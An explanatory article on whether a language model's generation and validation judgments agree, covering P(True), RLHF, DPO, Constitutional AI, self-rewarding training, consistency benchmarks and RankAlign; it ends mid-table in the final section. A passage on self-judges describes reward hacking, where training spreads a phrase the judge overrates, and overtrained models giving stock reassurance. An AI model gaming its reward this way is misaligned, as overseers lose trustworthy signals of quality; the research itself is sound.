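# Using a language model as its own reward model or classifier when its generation and validation judgments disagree

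## How a language model comes to judge its own answers

A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to the possible continuations of a prompt. The same model can therefore answer a question and, under a different prompt, judge an answer, and its answers and judgments sometimes conflict. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8" with 15, but when given the prompt "7+8=15, True or False", it replied "False". Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) open *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* with this example. They call a prompt that asks for an answer a generator query. A validator query asks the model to judge an answer already in the prompt, by yes or no, by a score, or by a choice between two answers. The "generator" and the "validator" are the same model in these two roles. A generator-validator disagreement occurs when the validator rejects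 what the generator produced or ranks answers differently. Even GPT-4 was consistent only 76% of the time by Li and colleagues' measure.

A language model's generation and validation judgments can disagree because they come from different probability distributions. The generator query produces a distribution over answers, and the validator query produces one over the words "True" and "False". Training on ordinary text shapes both distributions but does not force them to agree.

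Disagreement between a model's answers and its judgments of them matters because developers use those judgments to filter the model's outputs, label data and supply the reward in further training. Rewarding ChatGPT according to its own judgment that 7+8=15 is false would train it away from the correct answer.

### How a verdict becomes a number

The simplest method is to measure the probability the model assigns to "True". In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models a question, a proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each label. They call the result P(True). If a model assigns 0.6 to A, 0.2 to B and the rest to other words, dividing A's 0.6 by their sum, 0.8, gives a judgment of 0.75.

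A prompt can also ask for a score, often out of 5 or 10. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a prompt with five criteria worth a point each, from relevance to expert quality. The model writes a short justification and then the total. Scores vary from one run to the next, so they averaged three sampled judgments of each answer. Such scales are coarse, and many answers in their seed data received a 4. A pair of answers with equal scores provides no preference to train on.

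The third format is a choice between two answers in the prompt, and the judgment is the probability that the model names a given one as better. The order of the answers and the wording of the prompt can both change the judgment, so Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, averaged over both orders and two versions of the prompt. A choice between two answers also cannot express that both are bad. This matters because picking among options seems to be easier for models than rejecting all of them. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and their largest model was biased against choosing that option.

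People use the term LLM-as-a-judge for a language model prompted in any of these ways, whether the answers are its own or another model's.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The usual way to train a language model on judgments of quality is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. Human labelers first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Labelers then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, which yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

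To get from comparisons to scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

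A neural network, the reward model, learns to estimate these scores. For each comparison in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's weights. The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred answer well above the other. The labelers' judgments limit how good the reward model can be. OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had not been trained on with 69.6% accuracy.

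In the last step the language model, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, a copy from before this step. The KL term (for Kullback-Leibler divergence) is zero when the two assign the same probabilities and grows as they part, and $\beta$ sets its weight. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

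Li and colleagues write that RLHF uses validator queries as reward models, but this simplifies standard RLHF, in which a separate model scores the policy's answers and nobody asks the policy to judge them. Ouyang and colleagues started their reward model from a fine-tuned language model, but they removed the layer that produces words, trained the network to output a single number, and kept it separate from the policy from then on. Their reward model had 6 billion parameters and scored the answers of a policy with 175 billion, partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable. ChatGPT's mistaken "False" therefore does not by itself show that a standard reward model would give 15 a low score. The reward model may have faults of its own, some of them perhaps inherited from the same pretraining, but finding them requires examining the reward model itself.

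### Direct preference optimization and the implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the objective above is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

This is the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards high-reward answers, and $Z(x)$ makes them sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is out of reach. But the equation also runs backwards. Solved for the reward, it becomes

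$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_r(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and the awkward last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only differences between rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is the implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

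Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces the reward model's score in the comparison loss with this expression and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Training updates give the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order.

The implicit reward measures how much training has changed an answer's probability, not how probable the answer is. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has made one answer ten times as probable and another one tenth as probable, their implicit rewards are about 0.23 and −0.23. This difference corresponds to a 61% preference for the first answer, even if it is still the less probable of the two.

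In ordinary DPO, the preferences come from people and the model is never prompted to judge answers, though the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, is easy to misread as a claim about self-judgment. Still, a model trained this way can evaluate an answer both through the implicit reward in its probabilities and through the judgment it gives when prompted. These two evaluations can disagree, and Zhou and colleagues built their method around such conflicts.

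### When developers do query the model

Validator queries enter training through methods that replace the human labeler with a language model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early example, a method developed at Anthropic to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. In its supervised phase, a model answered a provocative prompt, criticised its own answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful.

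The reinforcement learning phase used a true validator query. A "feedback model" received two of the assistant's answers, labelled A and B, along with one of 16 principles drawn at random, and the normalised probabilities of the two letters became the preference label. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a separate preference model on the mixture, and used that model to supply the reward. They describe the labels as coming both from the language model itself and from an independent model. Both descriptions are partly true, because the feedback model was typically a pretrained language model and not the assistant in training.

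Labels that kept the feedback model's probabilities worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. But when the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. The assistant behaved better when Bai and colleagues limited those probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6.

Yuan and colleagues had the model being trained score its own answers. In each round, the current model writes four candidate answers per prompt and scores them, and the best and worst become a preference pair for DPO. The trained model then judges the next round. They wanted to avoid a reward model that stays frozen while the policy improves.

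Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, judged its own answers to learn tasks without checkable answers. Kimi's own page calls this a "self-judging mechanism". The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how K2 acts as a critic, comparing pairs of its own replies against written rubrics. Some of these rubrics are designed to prevent reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward while real quality stalls or falls. Training also keeps updating the critic with results from checkable tasks such as mathematics and code. Moonshot's engineers expect this to improve its judgment on subjective tasks too.

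In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude uses its constitution, a document on how it should behave, to construct training data for future versions, including rankings of possible responses. DeepSeek released DeepSeek V4 on April 24 (DeepSeek, 2026). The technical notes on it, *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), describe a policy that is trained jointly to answer and evaluate, and that serves as its own reward model on tasks that are hard to verify.

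A frozen judge can also be a different model from the one being trained. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a frozen 8-billion-parameter Qwen model answers yes or no for each criterion of a rubric, and the weighted sum of these verdicts is the reward for a smaller Qwen policy. Other methods reward an answer for matching the model's other answers to the same question, without asking for a verdict.

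| Arrangement | Source of the judgment | The judge during training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | A network trained on human comparisons | Stays fixed while the policy changes | InstructGPT, from Ouyang and colleagues |
| Frozen self-judge | A fixed snapshot or near relative of the policy, answering validator queries | Stays fixed | The feedback model of Bai and colleagues, one step removed from the reward |
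| Live self-judge | The model in training, answering validator queries | Changes with the policy, continuously or between rounds | Yuan and colleagues; Kimi K2 |
| Agreement among samples | The share of the model's own answers that match | Changes with the policy | Rewards by majority vote |
| One-off classifier | A validator query about a finished answer | No training on the verdict | Keeping answers with a high P(True), as in Kadavath and colleagues |

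### Two tests of a self-issued judgment

However a model is set up to judge its own answers, its judgments are sound only if it rates its better answers higher. That is enough for a one-off classifier, but if the judgments are used to train the model, this must also stay true for the answers that training makes common.

Kadavath and colleagues found that answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more often correct than answers in general, and that this advantage grew with model size. But models had more trouble judging their own samples than answers written by people. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) for a typical sample was close to 0.5. Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. One likely reason is that a model's own mistakes are the ones it rates as plausible. A good score on a fixed set of other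 people's answers, such as the 438 comparisons Bai and colleagues used to check their judges, is therefore encouraging but does not show that a model can judge its own answers.

The first test measures whether the judge ranks answers correctly, so a judge can pass it even if its scores are all too high or too low. The K2 training algorithm subtracts from each reward the average for all sampled answers to the same prompt, so a judge that overrates them all by the same amount does no damage. ChatGPT's "False" for 15 would likewise be harmless in such a scheme if the model gave 14 and 16 an even lower chance of being true. A classifier with a fixed cut-off, however, would reject 15, the correct answer.

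The second question arises because training changes which answers the judge scores. Suppose a judge ranks ordinary answers well but gives the top score to any answer ending with "I have checked this carefully", and only one answer in a thousand ends that way. The flaw would barely affect the judge's measured accuracy on the model's present answers. But reinforcement learning would make the phrase more common, since every answer ending with it earns a high reward, and most answers might soon include it. Bai and colleagues saw something close to this in models they had trained for too long, which responded to most of the provocative prompts with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

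The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from answers on which the judge was reliable, but it does not make the judge more reliable on other answers. With a live judge, each update to the policy can also change the verdicts, so checking the judge before training does not establish how reliable it will be by the end.

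## How often the two judgments disagree

Li and colleagues' measure of GV-consistency is based on asking a model a question, showing it the answer it gave, and recording whether it accepts that answer. This doesn't require an answer key, which would be needed to check whether the model's judgments are correct.

They begin with a naive definition. For a task input $x$, let $g(x)$ be the model's response to the generator query and $v(x, g(x))$ its verdict on that response, 1 for yes and −1 for no. The pair is consistent if the verdict is yes:

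$$c = \mathbf{1}\big[v(x, g(x)) = 1\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the average of $c$ is the share of consistent pairs.

Under this definition, a validator that says yes to everything scores 100%. It would accept 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, but also 16. Real models can also be biased toward yes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B thousands of trivia questions, and it answered 75.5% of them correctly. The model then accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so it would be about 91% consistent by the naive definition.

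### Making the consistent verdict random

Li and colleagues fixed this by making sure that the consistent verdict is sometimes yes and sometimes no. In arithmetic, for example, they ask the generator for a right answer ($r = 1$) or a wrong one ($r = -1$), chosen at random. The validator query doesn't mention which. The model is consistent if it accepts what it produced as a right answer or rejects what it produced as a wrong one:

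$$c = \mathbf{1}\big[r = v(x, g(x, r))\big]$$

For the question "What is 89541 − 9374?", the generator in the paper's sample response gives 80167 as the correct answer and 98815 as the incorrect one. If $r = 1$, the validator receives 80167, and the verdict "True" makes $v = 1$, which matches $r$, so $c = 1$. If $r = -1$, the validator receives 98815. "False" then gives $v = -1$ and $c = 1$, while "True" gives $v = 1$ and $c = 0$. A validator that always outputs "True" therefore gets $c = 1$ on half of the items.

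Other tasks use a choice between two options, whose order Li and colleagues shuffle. In one style item, the model has to make the sentence "The economy is bad" more humorous, and it writes a joke about lighting a fire with a dollar bill. In the validator query, the model then picks the more humorous of the two sentences, A or B. Here $r$ is 1 if the joke is option A and −1 if it is option B, and $v$ is 1 if the model picks A and −1 if it picks B. Since $r$ now changes the validator query and not the generator query, the formula becomes $c = \mathbf{1}[r = v(x, g(x), r)]$. If the joke is option B and the model picks A, then $r = -1$, $v = 1$ and $c = 0$. A model that always picks A also scores 50%.

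A validator that outputs "True" with probability $p$ regardless of the answer also has an expected score of $\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. A bias towards yes now lowers the score. If Gemma accepted mistakes made on request as often as it accepted its accidental ones, it would score (98 + 32)/2, or 65%, instead of 91%.

### The 2023 scores

The benchmark has six tasks:

| Task | What the generator does | What the validator decides | What is random |
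|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Adds or subtracts numbers of up to five digits, rightly or wrongly | Is the answer correct? | The request |
| Plan arithmetic | Changes one integer in an expression such as 4×19 + 3×11 so that it equals a target, or doesn't | Does it equal the target? | The request |
| Harmful questions | Answers a harmful question innocuously or harmfully | Is the text harmful? | The request |
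| Question answering | Gives one correct and one misleading answer to a trivia question | Which answer is correct? | The order |
| Style transfer | Rewrites a sentence in a given style | Which text fits the style better? | The order |
| Prompt prioritization | Writes in the role of a persona, on a topic that may conflict with the persona's beliefs | Which of two personas is likelier to have written this? | The order |

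Li and colleagues ran these tasks in June 2023 on three OpenAI models and on Alpaca-30B, an open model. Each score is the percentage of pairs that were consistent, and chance is 50%.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.7 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 53.9 |
| Plan arithmetic | 66.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 50.2 |
| Harmful questions | – | – | – | 51.6 |
| Question answering | 89.6 | 86.9 | 95.3 | 79.9 |
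| Style transfer | 92.6 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 74.6 |
| Prompt prioritization | 79.6 | 68.0 | 52.0 | 49.0 |
| Average | 79.1 | 77.0 | 75.8 | 59.9 |

GPT-4's average of 75.8% is only about halfway between chance and perfect consistency, and Alpaca-30B was close to chance on four of the six tasks. Consistency varied widely between tasks. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on question answering but 52.0% on prompt prioritization.

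The averages for the OpenAI models exclude the harmful questions task. The GPT models answered every request with the same template, such as "I am a helpful AI agent", so the validator had no harmful answers to reject. This exclusion barely affects the comparison, since Alpaca-30B would average 61.5% on the other five tasks.

GPT-3.5 scores higher than GPT-4 because of the prompt prioritization task. When the persona and the topic clashed, GPT-3.5 often refused to write the text and named its persona in the refusal, which made the validator's question easy. GPT-4 never did this. Without that task, GPT-4 leads with 81.8%, and the other two OpenAI models have about 79% each.

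Prompt prioritization also has some noisy labels. One item asks an advocate for gun control to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment. The advocate could praise the amendment for the precedent it set, so a validator that picked the other persona would not really contradict the generator. Li and colleagues read 40 of the items with a built-in conflict and found that 22.5% could reasonably satisfy both sides. That is about 11% of the whole task, too little to explain a score of 52.0%.

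### What the score leaves open

A consistency score does not identify which side made the mistake. Suppose the generator does what the prompt asks with probability $a$, the validator judges correctly with probability $b$, and their errors are independent. On a true-or-false task the two agree when both succeed or both fail:

$$P(c = 1) = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

An agreement rate of 76% could mean that the generator is always right and the validator is right 76% of the time, or the reverse. It could equally mean that each is right 86% of the time.

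Alpaca-30B's results on plan arithmetic show that the consistency score can be misleading on its own. With prompts that made the model reason step by step, its validator was 97% accurate, its generator was only 44% accurate, and the two were consistent 71.2% of the time. If the generator always missed the target when asked to, which is easy, it did what the prompt asked about 72% of the time overall, and the formula gives a consistency of 71%. On that assumption, nearly all of the disagreement came from the generator's failures, and a developer who took the score as evidence of a bad validator would have discarded the more reliable of the two.

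Requests for wrong answers cause a related problem, because the score is calculated as if the generator always did what it was asked. One of the paper's examples asks for a change to 4×19 + 3×11 that makes it equal 52. Alpaca-30B answers 4×7 + 3×11, which equals 61, and then judges that answer "False". The verdict is correct, but the pair counts as a disagreement. If the request had been for any value except 52, the same answer and verdict would have counted as agreement. In question answering, the generator's "correct" and "misleading" answers may both be wrong, in which case the score measures only whether the model still favors the wrong answer it had labeled "correct".

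When the two judgments disagree, an answer key shows which one was wrong. In Kumaran and colleagues' data, roughly five out of six of its own answers that Gemma rejected were wrong, so most of the disagreements were useful corrections.

The score also depends heavily on how the validator query is phrased. When Li and colleagues replaced the choice between two answers with a true-or-false question, Alpaca-30B's consistency on question answering dropped from 79.9% to 51.3%, about what chance would give. Its accuracy as a validator, measured separately on answers with known labels, was about the same in both formats (65.4% and 66.1%). Li and colleagues also raised Alpaca-30B's consistency on arithmetic from 53.9% to 62.9% by having the validator write out the calculation before giving its verdict. On plan arithmetic, where both the generator and the validator reasoned in steps, consistency rose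 from 50.2% to 71.2%.

Changing two words in a prompt can affect a model's accuracy. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5's accuracy on true-or-false maths questions fell by 15% in one setting and 26.67% in another when the prompt said "Yes or No" instead of "True or False". The drop shrank to about 0.33% when the prompt told the model to solve the problem first. *When to Rethink* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found that the choice of prompt still matters, as none of five verification prompts worked best on every benchmark.

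The benchmark covers only answers the model produced, and it scores each comparison as either a match or a mismatch. Ranking-based measures, such as the one in *RankAlign* (2025), compare the two judgments over a wider set of candidate answers.

### Measurements on newer models

There appears to be no published repeat of the six tasks from 2023 on models from 2025 or 2026, so GPT-4's 75.8% can't be compared directly with a score from a newer model. Several newer studies measure something similar, but with different tasks and prompts.

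The test closest in design comes from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). It covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. Nine models each wrote five true and five false examples of every concept. In a separate query, the model then judged whether each text was an example of the concept. Half of the requests were for false examples, so a model that always said yes would score 50%, much as in Li and colleagues' arithmetic task.

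Mancoridis and colleagues double the disagreement rate to get an "incoherence" score on which 1 means chance. Halving their scores gives the rates themselves:

| Model | Cases in which the model disagreed with itself |
|---|---|
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.5% |
| o1-mini (reasoning model) | 8% |
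| Llama 3.3 | 9.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 32% |

The two lowest rates belong to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This is consistent with the effect of step-by-step prompts on Alpaca-30B, but reasoning doesn't fully explain the differences, since Gemini 2.0 Flash had a lower rate than the reasoning model o1-mini. The rate also varies by subject. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two judgments disagreed 52% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

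In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts using twelve kinds of test. In a sample of 200 cases spread across the twelve tests, the models usually agreed with themselves in 166 (83%). Repeating each case five times mostly gave the same outcome, so random variation between runs explains little of the disagreement.

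Some tests were much harder than that average suggests. In one, the model edited a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then had to solve the edited question. GPT-5.2 chose that option only about 30% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 77%, with standard errors of 12 to 13 percentage points. A failure could come from either the solving or the editing, because a careless edit may leave one of the original options correct. In another test, models gave a correct answer with a deliberately incomplete justification, and later confirmed that the justification was incomplete in only 46% of cases.

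The overall rate of 83% is probably too high. In ten of the twelve tests, the consistent verdict is always yes. For instance, a model that has written an invalid example of a concept must then say whether the example is invalid. A validator that always says yes would get a perfect score on all ten, a flaw that Li and colleagues' randomisation removes. Mancoridis and Hitzig correct their scores for chance, but the correction leaves a perfect score unchanged. They acknowledge that more work is needed to separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. They also dropped multiple-choice questions that the model initially answered incorrectly, so the rate excludes many cases in which the model might have had a mistake to catch.

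Disagreement can also be low because a model misses its own errors. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B caught flaws in its own reasoning in only 17.3% of trials, compared with 44.1% for flaws in another model's reasoning. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes the same tendency in questions about medical images. For each of six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had produced that answer itself.

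Researchers testing a reasoning model must choose whether the validator sees the reasoning that led to the answer, a choice that did not arise for most of the 2023 tests. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that models passed about as many of their own answers when they judged them immediately after giving them as when they judged them as an outside party with the reasoning in view. When the reasoning was hidden, their pass rates were significantly different. Two studies of the same reasoning model could therefore report different disagreement rates only because one of them hid the reasoning.

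The rate probably also depends on how much the model has read about a subject. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They measured how accurately the models could state and check facts, but not whether the two judgments matched on a model's own answers. The models could do neither for facts with little coverage and both for well-covered facts. For facts with moderate coverage, they could often recognise a correct value that they could not produce, so a model would probably reject its own answers most often on these facts.

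In a separate experiment, Davidson and colleagues taught smaller models an invented fact and then trained them on a changed version of it. The models gave the new answer when asked for the fact, but still accepted the old answer when asked to check it. A consistency test that checked only the new answer would not detect this disagreement.

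## When disagreement is not an error

Most people who know that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing will accept either term but nearly always say "heart attack". They aren't contradicting themselves, because how common a wording is affects how often people use it, but not whether they believe what it says.

Questions with several correct answers have a similar effect. People asked to name a noble gas rarely pick oganesson, although it is as correct as helium. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, use both examples to argue that a language model's generator and validator scores should not be expected to match. A perfect validator would give each of the seven noble gases a probability near 1, but the generator has to divide a total probability of 1 among them. Some researchers favour an even split, and others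 want each answer's share to match how often people write it.

### Competition for probability

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described an early version of this problem in multiple-choice tests, where researchers took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the correct option is "whirlpool bath". A language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is not an option, and this can leave "whirlpool bath" with less probability than "puddle". GPT-3 also chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but chose "Canada" when the other option was "U.S. of A."

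One remedy is to divide an option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:", which cancels out much of the advantage of common wordings. This raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 61.0% to 66.7%, but lowered its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a text continues, from 57.6% to 53.5%.

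According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), competition from other wordings cannot change the model's choice if all unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the top two options have probabilities of 40% and 25% and the unlisted strings have 10%, adding the whole 10% to the second option would raise it only to 35%.

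Having several correct answers also makes it harder to read a model's confidence from its probabilities. If a model splits its probability evenly among $N$ correct answers, each gets $1/N$, so a model that knows all of them can look unsure. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin et al., 2026) tests this with 539 questions, each written in two versions. One version has a single correct answer, and the other accepts any of several, such as either main faction in the English Civil War. Across five models, accuracy was similar on both versions, but all 16 confidence measures were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on the version with several answers. The score for one of these measures, the probability of the answer itself, fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal.

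The largest drop, from 0.61 to 0.26, came from asking the models to state their confidence, although this method still worked fairly well with GPT-4.1. Asking for confidence is much like querying a validator, so this result suggests that real validators also have trouble when there are several correct answers, even though a validator can in principle accept all of them.

### RankAlign

*RankAlign* requires the generator's and validator's scores to correlate over all candidate answers to all questions, which is a stricter standard than GV-consistency. In one of its examples, the most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, was "fruit", but the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. It also strongly agreed that poodles are mammals, but was much less likely to continue "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal" than its "Yes" would suggest.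 A test that checked only the answers the model generated could miss the poodle case.

The two scores are log-odds. If $p_G$ is the probability that the generator gives an answer and $p_V$ is the probability that the validator accepts it, they are

$$\ell_G = \log\frac{p_G}{1-p_G}, \qquad \ell_V = \log\frac{p_V}{1-p_V}$$

In practice, the RankAlign researchers measured $p_G$ on the first token of the answer, which is a word or part of one.

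Their training method, also called RankAlign, takes two question-answer pairs that the generator scores clearly differently. Let $w$ be the validator query for the pair with the higher generator score and $l$ the query for the other. Training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log p(\text{Yes} \mid w) - \log p(\text{Yes} \mid l)]\big)$$

This loss has the same form as a reward model's loss, with the log-probability of "Yes" in place of the reward, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to the difference. The main version therefore trains the validator to follow the generator's ranking. A variant that trains the generator to follow the validator generally raised the correlation less.

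RankAlign was tested on three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using word categories, synonyms, missing last words and trivia. It raised the correlation by an average of 31.8 points, on a scale where 100 is perfect. For Gemma-2-2B on word categories, the correlation rose from 76.4 to 94.2. The effect also carried over to some other tasks. For example, training Gemma on word categories raised its correlation on trivia by 19.7 points.

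Higher correlation did not always mean better judgments. On word categories, the chance that Gemma's validator scored a random correct pair above a random incorrect one fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. The side effects were much larger on trivia, where every candidate answer in the data was correct:

| Model | Correlation | Correct answers the validator accepted | Correct answers whose first token was among the generator's top 100 |
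|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.4 → 56.8 | 63.7% → 39.8% | 88.6% → 44.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.0 → 70.0 | 100% → 5.0% | 86.8% → 86.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.3 → 65.4 | 64.3% → 0.0% | 92.2% → 91.3% |

After training, the validators of both Llama models rejected nearly every correct answer, even though their scores now tracked the generators' much more closely. The loss compares only the two probabilities of "Yes", so both can fall without penalty as long as their order is right. This makes the validators useless as classifiers with a fixed cut-off.

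Three of the four RankAlign researchers also worked on the 2026 paper, which objects to requiring the generator's and validator's rankings to match. A validator trained to follow the generator's ranking must assign lower confidence to "myocardial infarction" than to "heart attack", although both are correct. If the generator is trained to follow the validator, it must produce the two terms about equally often. Either kind of training would penalise a model for producing the more common term more often while judging both correct.

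### What a coherent speaker would do

Rodriguez and colleagues derive a better standard from an idealised speaker who is unsure which answers are valid. Let $S$ be a possible set of valid answers, and let $p(S)$ be the speaker's probability that $S$ is exactly the right set. The speaker's belief in a single answer $y$ is then the total probability of all the sets that contain it:

$$p_V(y) = \sum_{S \ni y} p(S)$$

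A consistent validator can assign beliefs near 1 to two different answers, because both can belong to the same set.

When the speaker answers the question, suppose it takes one set to be correct, with probability $p(S)$, and says only things in that set. Let $\pi(y \mid S)$ be the probability that it picks $y$ from $S$. This captures both its choice of wording and its preference among different correct answers. The probability of saying $y$ is then a mixture over the sets:

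$$p_G(y) = \sum_{S \ni y} p(S)\,\pi(y \mid S)$$

Since $\pi$ is at most 1, $p_G(y)$ can't exceed $p_V(y)$. It can be far lower, as it is for oganesson.

To remove the effect of frequency, Rodriguez and colleagues also consider what the speaker would say if someone asked for a wrong answer. It would then pick only from answers outside $S$, with probabilities $\pi'(y \mid S)$:

$$p_{G'}(y) = \sum_{S \not\ni y} p(S)\,\pi'(y \mid S)$$

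Dividing $p_G(y)$ by $p_V(y)$ gives $a(y)$, the average probability of picking $y$ across the sets in which it is valid. Dividing $p_{G'}(y)$ by $1 - p_V(y)$ gives $b(y)$, the average probability of picking $y$ as a wrong answer across the sets in which it is invalid. So $p_V = p_G/a$ and $1 - p_V = p_{G'}/b$, and dividing the first equation by the second gives the theorem:

$$\frac{p_V(y)}{1-p_V(y)} = \frac{p_G(y)}{p_{G'}(y)}\; r(y), \qquad r(y) = \frac{b(y)}{a(y)}$$

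This requires $0 < p_V < 1$ and a nonzero probability that the speaker picks $y$ in each role. If the speaker is equally likely to pick $y$ whether it fits a request for a right answer or a request for a wrong one, then $r = 1$ and the odds that $y$ is valid equal $p_G/p_{G'}$.

A question might have a common answer C ("heart attack"), a rare answer R ("myocardial infarction") and a wrong answer W ("stroke"). The speaker gives a probability of 0.85 to C and R both being valid, 0.10 to only C being valid, and 0.05 to only W being valid. Its probability that each answer is valid is therefore 0.95 for C (0.85 + 0.10), 0.85 for R and 0.05 for W.

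When C and R are both valid, the speaker says C 95% of the time. It therefore says C with probability 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.10 = 0.9075, R with probability 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0425, and W with probability 0.05. This coherent speaker says W more often than R, although it judges that R is probably right and W is almost certainly wrong.

Now someone asks the speaker for a wrong answer. If C and R are both valid, it has to say W. In the other two cases it can choose between R and one other answer, and suppose it picks R 5% of the time. The probabilities are then 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for C, 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075 for R, and 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.945 for W. Dividing by them restores the right order:

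| Answer | Belief $p_V$ | Says it as a right answer, $p_G$ | Says it as a wrong answer, $p_{G'}$ | $p_G/p_{G'}$ | Odds from belief, $p_V/(1-p_V)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.95 | 0.9075 | 0.0475 | 19.1 | 19.0 |
| R | 0.85 | 0.0425 | 0.0075 | 5.67 | 5.67 |
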